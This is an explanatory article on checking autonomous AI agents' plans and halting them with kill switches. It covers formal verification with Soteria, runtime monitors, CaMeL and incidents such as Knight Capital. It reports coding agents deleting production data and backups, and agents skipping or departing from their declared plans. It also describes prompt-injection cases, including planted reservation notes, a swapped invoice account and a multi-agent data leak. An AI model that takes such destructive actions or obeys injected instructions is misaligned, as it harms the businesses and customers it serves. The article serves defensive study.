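# Plan validation and kill switches for autonomous AI agents

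## How an agent acts and where it can be checked or stopped

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model that software connects to tools and runs in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Businesses use agents to edit code, answer customers and move money, so an agent's mistake can change a file or an account balance, not just produce wrong text as a chatbot's would. Two controls limit the damage while the agent is in use. Plan validation checks the agent's proposed actions against written rules or a reviewer's judgement before any of them run. A kill switch stops a running agent. What each control can do depends a good deal on how the agent works.

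### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The user types a task, and a program called the harness combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model may answer with a message for the user, which ends the turn. Or it may request a tool call, giving the name of an outside function and the arguments to run it with, for instance a command that displays a certain file. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call. Bolin notes that this can take hundreds of tool calls.

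Every action therefore exists as a short piece of structured text before it has any effect, and the harness can inspect that text and refuse to run it. The harness can't control what a tool does once it is running, so tools need separate limits. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, a restricted part of the machine, but tools that the user connects from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. The model also picks each action after seeing the last result, so nobody has a list of what the agent will do unless someone makes it write one first.

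The harness can keep a trace, an ordered record of the tool calls with their arguments and results. A trace is usually better evidence of what the agent did than its closing message. In an engineering guide to testing agents, Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends by saying it has booked the flight, when the flight is booked only if the database holds a reservation.

### An airline agent that cancels and refunds

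*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents in a simulated airline. The airline's database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has six tools that read from it and six that change it. When a customer asks to cancel a booking for a refund, the agent must first obtain the customer's ID, the reservation number and a reason. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent can't cancel and must hand over to a human. Otherwise, it may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason. Before changing anything, the agent must list the details and wait for an explicit yes. The refund reaches the original payment method within five to seven business days.

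The cancellation tool does not enforce these rules, and Barres and colleagues warn the agent of this in the policy text. If the agent calls the tool on a partly flown ticket, the tool will cancel it.

So something else has to enforce the policy. If a program does this, somebody must first turn the policy into specifications, which are rules about permitted behaviour precise enough for a program to check. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides specifications for this airline. One covers the half-flown ticket. Before any call that cancels a reservation, the trace must contain a call that checked the same reservation and confirmed that the customer had flown no part of it. Another requires the amount in a refund call to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so that the model cannot make it up.

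A plan is the sequence of actions that an agent proposes before it acts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines it as a finite list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which each item is an action from the agent's own set of tools, paired with the state of the world just before that action runs. In work by He and colleagues, plans can also branch, because the right next step often depends on what a lookup returns. They give an example of a faulty plan for handling cancellation requests, simplified so that having booked within the last 24 hours is the only ground for cancelling. The plan looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked, cancels if the answer is 24 hours or less, and otherwise declines. No step checks whether the customer has already flown, so the plan would grant a cancellation to someone who booked in the evening,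 flew the next morning and asked to cancel at lunchtime.

### The points of intervention

A human or software reviewer can first catch the missing step before the agent calls any tool, when the whole plan can be checked for omissions. The checker that He and colleagues built rejects the plan at this point and sends it back to the model with a diagnosis. No booking has changed yet, so nothing has to be undone. However, a plan check cannot make the agent follow the plan afterwards.

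A runtime monitor, a program that sits between the model and the tools, can also block a tool call just before it runs. The one in *Soteria* adds the proposed call to the trace so far and tests whether the longer trace would break a specification. It works with the real reservation and the real answer about flown segments, whereas the plan check had to allow for every possible answer. It also catches the bad cancellation even if the agent has departed from its plan. But the monitor can act too late. If the agent has already cancelled the ticket when the monitor blocks a made-up refund amount, the customer has no seat and no money, and the block by itself doesn't fix that.

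People or programs can also watch the agent's records during the run and raise an alarm. This activity monitoring is useful for catching problems that no single call reveals, such as two hundred refunds in an hour at an airline that normally issues ten. To stop the agent, a person or program must then send a stop command, the signal that triggers the kill switch. Whether that happens depends on how much of the agent's activity the operator can see.

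Once the agent has stopped, the operator has to work out from the trace and the airline's database which cancellations went through, and then undo them where possible. If a cancellation can't be undone, the operator has to offset it with a new action, called a compensating action, such as a replacement booking for a passenger who lost a seat.

### Preventing, detecting, halting and repairing

Someone who installs a control for one of these jobs can easily believe it does another. Preventing keeps the wrongful cancellation out of the database, detecting alerts someone that it got in, halting stops the agent from making another, and repairing gets the passenger back on a flight.

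A 2012 trading disaster that involved no AI shows how different the jobs of checking a system and stopping it can be. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened when Knight, a stockbroker, installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and the old code on it could no longer tell when it had filled an order. On the morning of 1 August, that server received 212 customer orders and kept trading for them, and Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

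From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems detected the error and sent staff 97 e-mails identifying it. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw positions building up on the firm's monitoring tool, but it displayed trades only after they happened and had no connection to the software that sent the orders, so staff could not use it to stop the orders. Knight also had preventive controls, but they screened orders on their way into the router, and no control compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

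Knight had no procedure for halting the router. Staff looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which triggered the old code on those servers too. When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million on these positions. A faster halt would have made them smaller, but Knight would still have had to close them.

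Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. TechTarget, a trade publication, gives the example of a support agent that issues refunds outside the policy, and suggests that the kill switch disable the agent, revoke its access to tools and end its sessions. These steps prevent further refunds, but somebody still has to find the ones the agent has already paid and try to recover the money.

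### Reversible and irreversible actions

How useful a late control is depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Looking up a reservation changes nothing. The policy gives the agent no way to reinstate a cancelled booking, so the agent would have to book the passenger again at the current fare, if seats remain. The airline may recover a mistaken refund by charging the customer again, if the customer doesn't dispute it. An e-mail to the customer can't be recalled. Sometimes a business rule makes an action irreversible even though it is technically possible to undo. The simulated airline lets customers add checked bags but not remove them, so a bag the agent adds by mistake stays on the booking, possibly at a charge of $50.

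Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents and found that only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. This is only partly reassuring. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls one at a time, with little view of the customer's wider systems. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an earlier version of a file is often available. An agent that mostly handles cancellations and refunds would probably have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

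People also don't always know which kind of action they are dealing with. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. According to the Financial Express article *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the deletion took a single request and nine seconds, with no confirmation step. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, whether it could recover the data. Crane later confirmed that the data was back.

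Nine seconds is too short for anybody to react. TechRadar, in *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, reported an allegation that another coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second, and Knight's router averaged nearly 1,500 trades a second. The number of actions an agent takes before it halts is roughly its rate multiplied by the delay, which includes the time to notice the problem, decide to stop the agent and have the stop command take effect. In 30 seconds, a system running at Knight's rate makes about 44,000 trades, while an agent that makes one tool call every two seconds makes 15 calls. Those 15 calls do no harm if they are all lookups, but if the third is a deletion, the halt comes too late to prevent it.

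Yet people who work with agents tend to stop checking each step. In Anthropic's data, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are watching. Relying on interruption instead of approval seems sensible for code edits, but with refunds, the payment may go out before anyone stops the agent.

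### Origins in factories and trading

The kill switch comes from heavy machinery. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, calls for a stop that a person can trigger with a single action, that overrides the machine's other operations and that lasts until a person resets it. Designers may not use it as a substitute for guards and other safeguards, and the European Union's machinery regulation requires it to stop connected equipment too if that equipment would be dangerous left running. Automated trading applied the idea to software. Under a European rule headed *Kill functionality*, an investment firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at once, and must know which algorithm sent each one. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities regulator, considers this essential for when an algorithm goes wrong. The rule doesn't cover completed trades.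 The handbook of the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, also requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders and suspend the member's access. An agent's operator often has no outside party that can step in like this. The airline's agent may send a refund through a payment company whose systems go on processing whatever they have accepted, and Crane had to alert Railway's chief executive through public posts on X. ISO also wants the button designed so that nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing it, which is harder to achieve with an agent. If the operator stops the airline's agent between the cancellation and the refund, the customer has lost the flight and is still waiting for the money.

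## What a plan must contain before it can be checked

The checker built by He and colleagues could find the missing step in the airline's cancellation plan because their planner writes plans in a language with explicit states and branches. A program could not have reliably tested a plan written as a paragraph of English.

### Plan formats

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes plans that range from a numbered list of English instructions to structured data and graphs. The table shows one step of the airline task in four forms. The step is to cancel a booking if the customer hasn't flown yet.

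| Form | The step | What a program can read | What it can't read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | "Make sure they haven't flown, then cancel." | Nothing dependable | Which tools and which booking |
| Typed list of tool calls | `no_flights_flown("RES123")`, `cancel_reservation("RES123")` | The tools, their arguments and their order | Whether the cancellation depends on the answer to the check |
| Workflow graph | A "check flown" box, with an arrow marked "none flown" to a "cancel RES123" box | Every route to the cancellation, with its conditions | Anything inside a box that only has an English label |
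| Program | `if no_flights_flown(rid): cancel_reservation(rid)` | The routes, and how values pass between steps | In unrestricted code, sometimes even which calls will run |

The typed list is the plan format most likely to mislead. A program can confirm that a step before the cancellation checks whether the flight has already been flown, but the list cancels the booking whatever that step returns. Lists are fine for tasks with no decisions. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) uses one, and its planner must first ask the user for any missing information.

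The source of each argument also matters. The planner in *SIEVE* (2025) has to specify whether each argument comes from the user's request, comes from an earlier step's output or is a fixed value. Without this information, a program couldn't check a plan against the airline's rule on refund amounts.

Graphs and programs can hold much the same information, but a general-purpose program can be very hard to analyse, so designers restrict the language. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) allows six kinds of step: fetching a stored result, calling a tool, having an isolated model read some text, showing output to the user, branching and looping. Plans can't do arithmetic, so the airline would need a tool to work out how many hours ago the customer booked. These restrictions let a checker trace every value from the step that produces it to the steps that use it.

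For each action, a checkable plan must state which tool to call, where each argument comes from, what condition must hold before the call, and what happens if that condition fails.

### Planning first and acting afterwards

An agent in the ordinary loop, often called ReAct (for "reason and act"), has no plan to check. The alternative is plan-then-execute, in which a planner, usually a capable language model, writes the whole plan from the user's request. A verifier, which can be a person, a second model or a rule-checking program, inspects the plan before any tool runs. If the verifier finds a problem, the planner or a separate refiner repairs the plan. Once the plan is approved, the executor carries out the steps one at a time, calling the tools and keeping the results for later steps.

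The executor may be ordinary code, a small model or a full ReAct agent. A plan for a ReAct agent might contain a step such as "sort out the customer's refund", and the agent would decide which tool calls to make. The verifier would then have approved a goal without seeing the calls.

Del Rosario and colleagues argue that plan-then-execute is also cheaper, because the expensive model runs once instead of at every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) partly supports this with measurements on agents that operate a computer. Relative to an agent with no defence, a design that planned once had a token overhead of 1.88×, against 29.6× for one that called its planner again at every step. Planning once therefore cost less than replanning at every step, but more than using no defence.

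### Instructions hidden in the data

The main security argument for planning first is that it limits prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. Suppose a note in a reservation record contains an instruction to cancel the customer's other bookings. A ReAct agent reads the note before choosing its next action and may obey it. If the planner finishes the plan before the agent looks up the record, the note can't add a call to the plan.

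Some attacks don't need an extra call. In an example from Girrens and Wang, an invoice contains an attacker's bank account number, and the agent follows the right steps to pay the bill but sends the money to the wrong account. Untrusted data can also determine which of the plan's existing branches the executor takes.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, from AgentDojo, a widely used test that plants malicious instructions in an agent's data. In 97 of them, the attack needs calls that a plan for the task would not normally contain, so planning first generally stops it. In the other 47, the plan's own steps could be enough to carry out the attack.

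One exception among the 97 is a task that asks the agent to read a file and do exactly what it says. The planner sometimes wrote a program that could call any tool the file named, which gave control back to the file's author. A checker could not tell what such a program would do, even after reading every line.

These defences also assume that the user is trustworthy. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, but the airline agent's user is a customer, who may want a refund that the policy forbids. If the customer falsely writes that a supervisor has approved the refund, the planner reads this before it writes the plan, so locking the plan afterwards doesn't help.

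A blunter defence is to take tools away. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that it is enough, once the agent first reads untrusted text, to permanently withdraw the tools an injection could use. The proof covers injections that each make a single call on a schedule fixed in advance, and it excludes an untrusted planner. The airline could hardly use this defence if it regarded reservation records as untrusted, since the agent has to read a record before it can cancel the reservation.

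### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL is a well-known design that plans before reading untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) both describe how it works. A privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns its answer in a set format. The answer goes into a variable that the privileged model never reads.

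Nikolaou and colleagues give a three-line program as an example. It reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's e-mail address from them, and sends a message about a meeting to that address. Someone who posts a false address in the channel can't add a line to the program, but could receive the message meant for Bob.

The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before a tool call, it can run a policy, a small function that checks the arguments and their labels and then allows or blocks the call. For instance, a policy could block a message to an address that came from an untrusted source.

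The protection can fail when one CaMeL agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent handled the database text as data, but then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that e-mailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

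The remedy was to pass such text through a separate channel that the second planner can't read. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of trials without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with the separate channel. These are averages across models that differed widely. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though stronger attacks might have worked.

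On 112 multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had set no policies, so policy refusals can't explain the drop. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to process each tool's output before it has seen any. To get reasonable results, the team had to add a description of the output format to every tool.

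Policies further reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks without attacks, two models completed 32 and 34 of 48 runs with policies off, and 18 each with them on. Many legitimate tasks, such as paying a friend whose bank details are on the friend's website, need the agent to act on untrusted data. With Girrens and Wang's own design, task completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0% when they turned on checks of where data came from and where it could go.

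CaMeL's results on the whole of AgentDojo vary widely. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted copy of the released code completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks and that none of 629 attacks succeeded. Earlier figures, reprinted in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), show CaMeL completing 1.4% of the travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.3% with o4-mini set to high reasoning effort. A completion rate for CaMeL therefore means little without the name of the model that wrote the plans.

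### What the planner doesn't know yet

The refund amount isn't available when the planner writes the airline's refund step, so the plan can only say that the amount will come from the booking record. A checker can confirm that source in advance, but something else has to check the amount once it exists. Nikolaou and colleagues' checker examines the order of calls and the sources of data before any tool runs, and leaves tests of actual values to CaMeL's policies during the run. In *ActGuard* (2026), the agent predicts at each step which tools might come next, rather than writing a full plan. It doesn't predict their arguments, because those depend too heavily on results that haven't arrived.

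The planner may also fail to foresee a branch. A shopping agent might reach a checkout page that asks it to log in first, a harmless instruction from an outside source that the agent has to follow. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need any planning during the run, so AgentDojo favours defences that fix the plan at the start. They wrote 60 tasks that all need planning during the run, and CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of them.

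An agent that meets a case outside its plan must either stop or rewrite the plan. Girrens and Wang's system calls the planner once per request, and any failure ends the attempt. The planner in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) may revise its plan after feedback, and labels the new version as replanned. The label can trigger another check, but it doesn't identify what changed.

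A plan's approval still holds if the executor fills in the refund amount from the source that the plan named, or takes a branch that the checker has already examined. The approval lapses, and the plan must be checked again, if the planner adds, removes or reorders calls, changes a condition, or takes an argument from a different source. For example, if the refund fails because the customer's card account has closed and the planner proposes another card, the plan needs a new check even though only one argument has changed, because a thief would want to change that argument. Retrying the same refund also needs care, because the first payment may have gone through despite the error.

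The new check has to start from the current state of the booking. A plan to just decline the request might have been acceptable at first, but not once the agent has cancelled the ticket.

Rewriting a plan can also let prompt injection back in, because the planner may see text it was previously protected from. When a program fails, CaMeL censors the error messages before returning them to its planner, but *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that this carries no formal guarantee. The agent in that paper tests its program on simulated data until it works, and only then runs it on the real accounts. Nikolaou and colleagues also repair plans before any tool runs, and recheck each one after repair.

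### Whether agents do what they planned

How far a detailed plan can be trusted to show what an agent will do depends on the executor. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then work through the task in a ReAct loop, with the plan in the prompt. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the models carried out their planned steps in order in only 21.5% to 27.4% of runs. The figure was 36.5% to 49.6% for plans of four or five steps and close to zero for plans of more than seven.

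The scoring was lenient because it allowed extra actions between the planned steps. For an airline, an extra action could be an unapproved refund. The percentages are also rough, because two people who judged a sample of the runs agreed only modestly. A plan's judged quality was a poor predictor of success, with a correlation never above 0.18 on the same tasks.

Agents also depart from plans that people give them. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent. In most of them, the agent was told to follow some version of this plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and test the patch. With the standard plan, GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 often left out phases or changed their order but added almost nothing, while Devstral-small kept to the order but added other work. Repeating the plan every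 five steps reduced the violations but did not eliminate them.

CaMeL's interpreter runs the program itself, so the model cannot skip a line. Oota and colleagues likewise built executors that use the plan's structure to decide what runs next, which keeps the steps in order. If the airline's executor works like this, the flown-flight check in an approved plan has to run before the cancellation. A ReAct agent that only has the plan as text in its prompt may cancel without running the check.

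## Checking a plan against formal rules

An executor that follows its plan exactly also carries out the plan's mistakes, so the plan needs checking before it runs. The strictest check is formal verification, in which a program tries to prove that every possible run of the plan obeys a given rule. Dantas and colleagues write the claim to be proved as π ⊨ φ, where π is the plan, φ is the rule and ⊨ means "satisfies".

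Checking every possible run is difficult. The airline's cancellation plan, for example, does one thing if the customer booked within the last 24 hours and another if not, and a booking can be any number of hours old. Testing the plan on sample bookings checks only those bookings. A verifier instead uses conditions such as "the booking is at most 24 hours old", each of which covers all the bookings that take the same branch.

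### Rules about order and data

The rule that the agent must check for flown flights before cancelling is a rule about order. He and colleagues write it in first-order logic:

∀ c : Cancel-Resv. ∃ c′ : No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ≺ means "came earlier than" and rid is the reservation's ID. The No-Flown tool returns "true" if the customer has flown no part of the trip. A run can break this rule by skipping the check, by checking a different reservation, or by cancelling after the check returns "false".

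The refund rule is about data flow:

∀ c : Refund-Resv. ∃ c′ : Get-Resv. c′.result ⇝ c.amount ∧ c′.rid = c.rid

The arrow ⇝ means that the value on the right depends on the value on the left. The last part requires the agent to have looked up the reservation it is refunding.

Some rules concern what must happen after an action. For example, an agent that writes a file may have to read it back to confirm the contents. When the agent proposes the write, a runtime monitor can't yet tell whether the read will follow, but a plan verifier can because the plan already contains the later steps.

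### The plan as states and transitions

Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, represents a plan as states joined by transitions. A transition can make one tool call, and it can have a guard, which is a condition that must be true for the plan to take it. Here is the faulty cancellation plan in simplified notation:

```
LOOKUP:       resv = Get-Resv(rid)                   → CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.booked_at, now)  → CHECK_RULES
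CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                           → DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                              → NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)               → DONE
```

The verifier goes through the plan and works out what must be true on arrival at each state. It gets these facts from the guards and from the tool contracts. A contract gives a precondition, which must be true before the call, and a postcondition, which will be true afterwards. If Σ(s) stands for the facts at state s, then a transition with guard g that calls a tool with postcondition Q leads to a state with these facts:

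Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ Q

When several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their facts with "or", because the run could have taken any of them. In the example, the facts at CHECK_RULES are that `resv` is the customer's reservation and `hrs` is the booking's age in hours. The branch to DO_CANCEL adds the fact that `hrs` is at most 24.

To check rules about whole runs, the verifier also keeps a step counter, a log of calls to each tool the rules mention, and, for each variable, a list of the tools whose results went into it. These records exist only in the proof. The verifier can then check a rule about order by comparing step numbers, and a rule about data flow by searching the variable's list.

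The list names tools but doesn't distinguish between calls to the same tool. Suppose a plan looks up two of a customer's reservations, then refunds the cheaper one at the price of the more expensive one. The plan would pass the data-flow rule because it looked up the cheaper reservation and the amount came from a reservation lookup. Catching this error would require a stricter rule that compares the amount with the price in the record of the reservation being refunded. The refund rule is an illustration and isn't one of the 24 airline formulas in the team's tests, which do compare values directly.

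### Three checks on the faulty plan

Soteria turns each check into logical statements and gives them to Dafny, an automated program verifier, to prove.

The first check covers tool contracts. At every call, the known facts must imply the tool's precondition:

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P

A payment tool might require a positive amount, for instance, and a plan would fail the check if any run could call the tool with an amount of zero. The faulty plan starts with a valid reservation ID and gives it to the cancellation tool, so it passes the check if the tool's contract requires only a valid ID.

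The second check is for progress, meaning that the plan can't get stuck. Every state must be reachable, and at every state with guards g₁ to gₙ, at least one guard must be true whatever the tools returned:

Σ(s) ⇒ (g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ)

The faulty plan passes this check too, because its guards at CHECK_RULES cover both bookings at most 24 hours old and older ones. If the guards had been "less than 24" and "more than 24", the plan would have failed, because a booking exactly 24 hours old would have matched neither.

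The verifier makes the third check, for policy, at every end state. On the path to NOT_PERMITTED, the plan cancels nothing, so the order rule holds. On the path to DONE, the log for Cancel-Resv has one entry. The rule requires a matching No-Flown call for that entry, but the log for No-Flown is empty, so Dafny reports an error and Soteria rejects the plan.

### The repaired plan

The repaired plan checks for flown flights after the lookup, and continues only if there are none:

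```
LOOKUP:       resv = Get-Resv(rid)                         → CHECK_FLOWN
CHECK_FLOWN:  ok = No-Flown(rid)                           → CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    if ok: hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.booked_at, now) → CHECK_RULES
              otherwise                                    → NOT_PERMITTED
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                                 → DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                                    → NOT_PERMITTED
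DO_CANCEL:    Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)                     → DONE
```

The guard `if ok` matters as much as the new call because it ensures that No-Flown returned "true" in every run that reaches DO_CANCEL. Without the guard, the log would contain a No-Flown call that might have returned "false", so the verifier would still reject the plan.

The repaired plan passes, but it departs from the airline's policy in one respect. If the customer has already flown, the policy requires the agent to hand over to a human, whereas under this plan the agent just declines the request. None of the 24 airline formulas requires the handover, so the verifier doesn't flag its absence.

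A request such as "cancel my reservation and refund me" needs a longer plan, with more places to go wrong. Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans, such as one for cancelling and one for refunding, each verified in advance and with its own contract. The planner can call a sub-plan as if it were a tool, and the verifier uses only its contract. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, sub-plans reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8. The planner produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning attempts with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. It succeeded on the first try 48.5% of the time with sub-plans and 23.3% without.

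Soteria gives the planner up to eight retries, each with a diagnosis of the last failure. If none passes every check, Soteria runs the best partly verified plan it has. It can't verify plans that loop back to an earlier state, so it rejects them.

### The runtime monitor

An unverified plan may run, and the executor, which is itself a language model, may not follow a verified one. By default, the executor receives the plan as a flowchart of the remaining steps and can still call any tool. The runtime monitor covers both cases because it checks the tool calls themselves against the same formulas. When it blocks a call, it returns the reason, such as a missing call to No-Flown, and the agent can then look for another path in the flowchart.

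After a tool runs, the monitor tests the result against the tool's postcondition. If the test fails, the monitor stops the whole run, because the contract was wrong and the proof about the plan can't be trusted. At the end of the task, the monitor looks for unmet obligations, such as a file that the agent wrote and never read back. It doesn't need a theorem prover for these checks because it works with actual values. The median step took about 1 second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it, because early blocks saved the agent from long detours.

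Soteria also has a strict mode, which accepts only fully verified plans and allows only the calls that the plan permits at each point. This can block harmless work. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, strict mode blocks the lookup of the other reservation when the plan allows only the cancellation.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks, 114 tasks from a simulated online shop, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs such as editing files and documents. They compared it with the model alone, with the policy in its prompt, and with three guardrails that check individual calls. NeMo Guardrails asks a model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts apply written rules. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a formula. The table gives Soteria's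 success rate, followed by that of the best alternative for the same model.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% / 50.0% | 35.1% / 20.2% | 11.6% / 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% / 36.0% | 45.6% / 38.6% | 16.3% / 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% / 30.0% | 56.1% / 31.6% | 9.3% / 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% / 56.0% | 90.4% / 46.5% | 18.6% / 11.6% |

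Soteria violated no formula in any run, while each of the alternatives violated some. But the monitor blocks calls that violate the formulas, and the team counted violations with the same formulas, so a working monitor will always have zero violations of any rule that forbids a call.

The success rates are more informative, because an agent can avoid violations by doing nothing. In the shop, Opus 4.6 without a guardrail often looked up the customer, the order and the product, then passed the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. It made the change every time when it had a plan that named the change and its arguments.

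Soteria's lead over AgentSpec is less certain for the smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

On Toolathlon, enforcing the rules with Soteria reduced the share of tasks that some models completed. If rule violations are ignored, Opus 4.6's completion rate fell from 30.2% without Soteria to 18.6% with it, and Haiku 4.5's fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. GPT-5.4-mini's rate stayed at 11.6%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose slightly. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on the rules. Some of Toolathlon's 41 formulas prevent real damage, such as the one against deleting resources in a live system. Others are closer to good practice, such as listing a directory before writing a file.

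Soteria cost more than using no guardrail on tasks that involve a conversation, because it writes a new plan at each turn. The average cost of an airline task rose from 3.1 cents to 12.5 cents with GPT-5.4-mini, and from 31.8 cents to 79.6 cents with Opus 4.6. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, the cost with Opus fell from 97.2 cents to 43.1 cents.

### What the plan check contributed

The team also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks, starting with a plan that nobody had checked.

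| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verification added | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Sub-plans added | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| Runtime monitor added | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

In the study, verifying the plan removed three violations with each model but left most in place, and adding the monitor removed the rest. A proof about a plan doesn't cover calls an agent makes outside it, and these agents were free to make such calls. The ablation did not include strict mode, under which verification might have removed more violations.

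It also didn't test the monitor without a plan, so it can't show how much the plan still adds once a monitor is in place. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, which used no plan and checked calls against the team's formulas, translated into AgentSpec's own format. It reached 50% success with 8 violations on GPT-5.4-mini, and 36% success with 14 violations on Gemini 3 Flash. This suggests the plan helps agents finish the job, though differences between the two monitors could account for part of the gap.

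### Model checking and workflow graphs

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) applies formal verification to everyday plans, such as a week's schedule or the cooking for a dinner party. GPT-4 writes the plan as a plain list of steps, so it can't branch. It also translates the user's rules into linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always" (G), "at some point from now on" (F) and "until" (U). A model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach, then tests the plan against the rules. If the plan breaks any, the checker reports them and GPT-4 tries again, with at most three attempts in all.

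VeriPlan translates each formal rule back into English, and the user ticks the ones that are correct. The user also sets how strict each rule is, and the checker is less likely to test a rule with a low setting. That is fine for a preference about coffee but not for a limit on refunds. In a study with 12 people, participants rated the plans and the system more highly with these features, but the ratings don't measure how many of the rules were correct.

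*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks workflows developers write in advance, rather than plans a model writes for each request. The program extracts the graph of a workflow built in any of four common agent frameworks and looks for faults such as steps that lead nowhere and exits that no path reaches. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority e-mail but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Testing would reveal this only if somebody tried a normal-priority e-mail, but the program finds it from the graph and prints the path that gets stuck. The program can also check every path against a rule about the order of steps. This exposed a missing human review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not reached.

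The team wrote 18 workflows to test the program, which found structural defects in 5 and found that 10 had no human approval step. They designed the set to include defects, so these figures don't show how common such faults are in practice.

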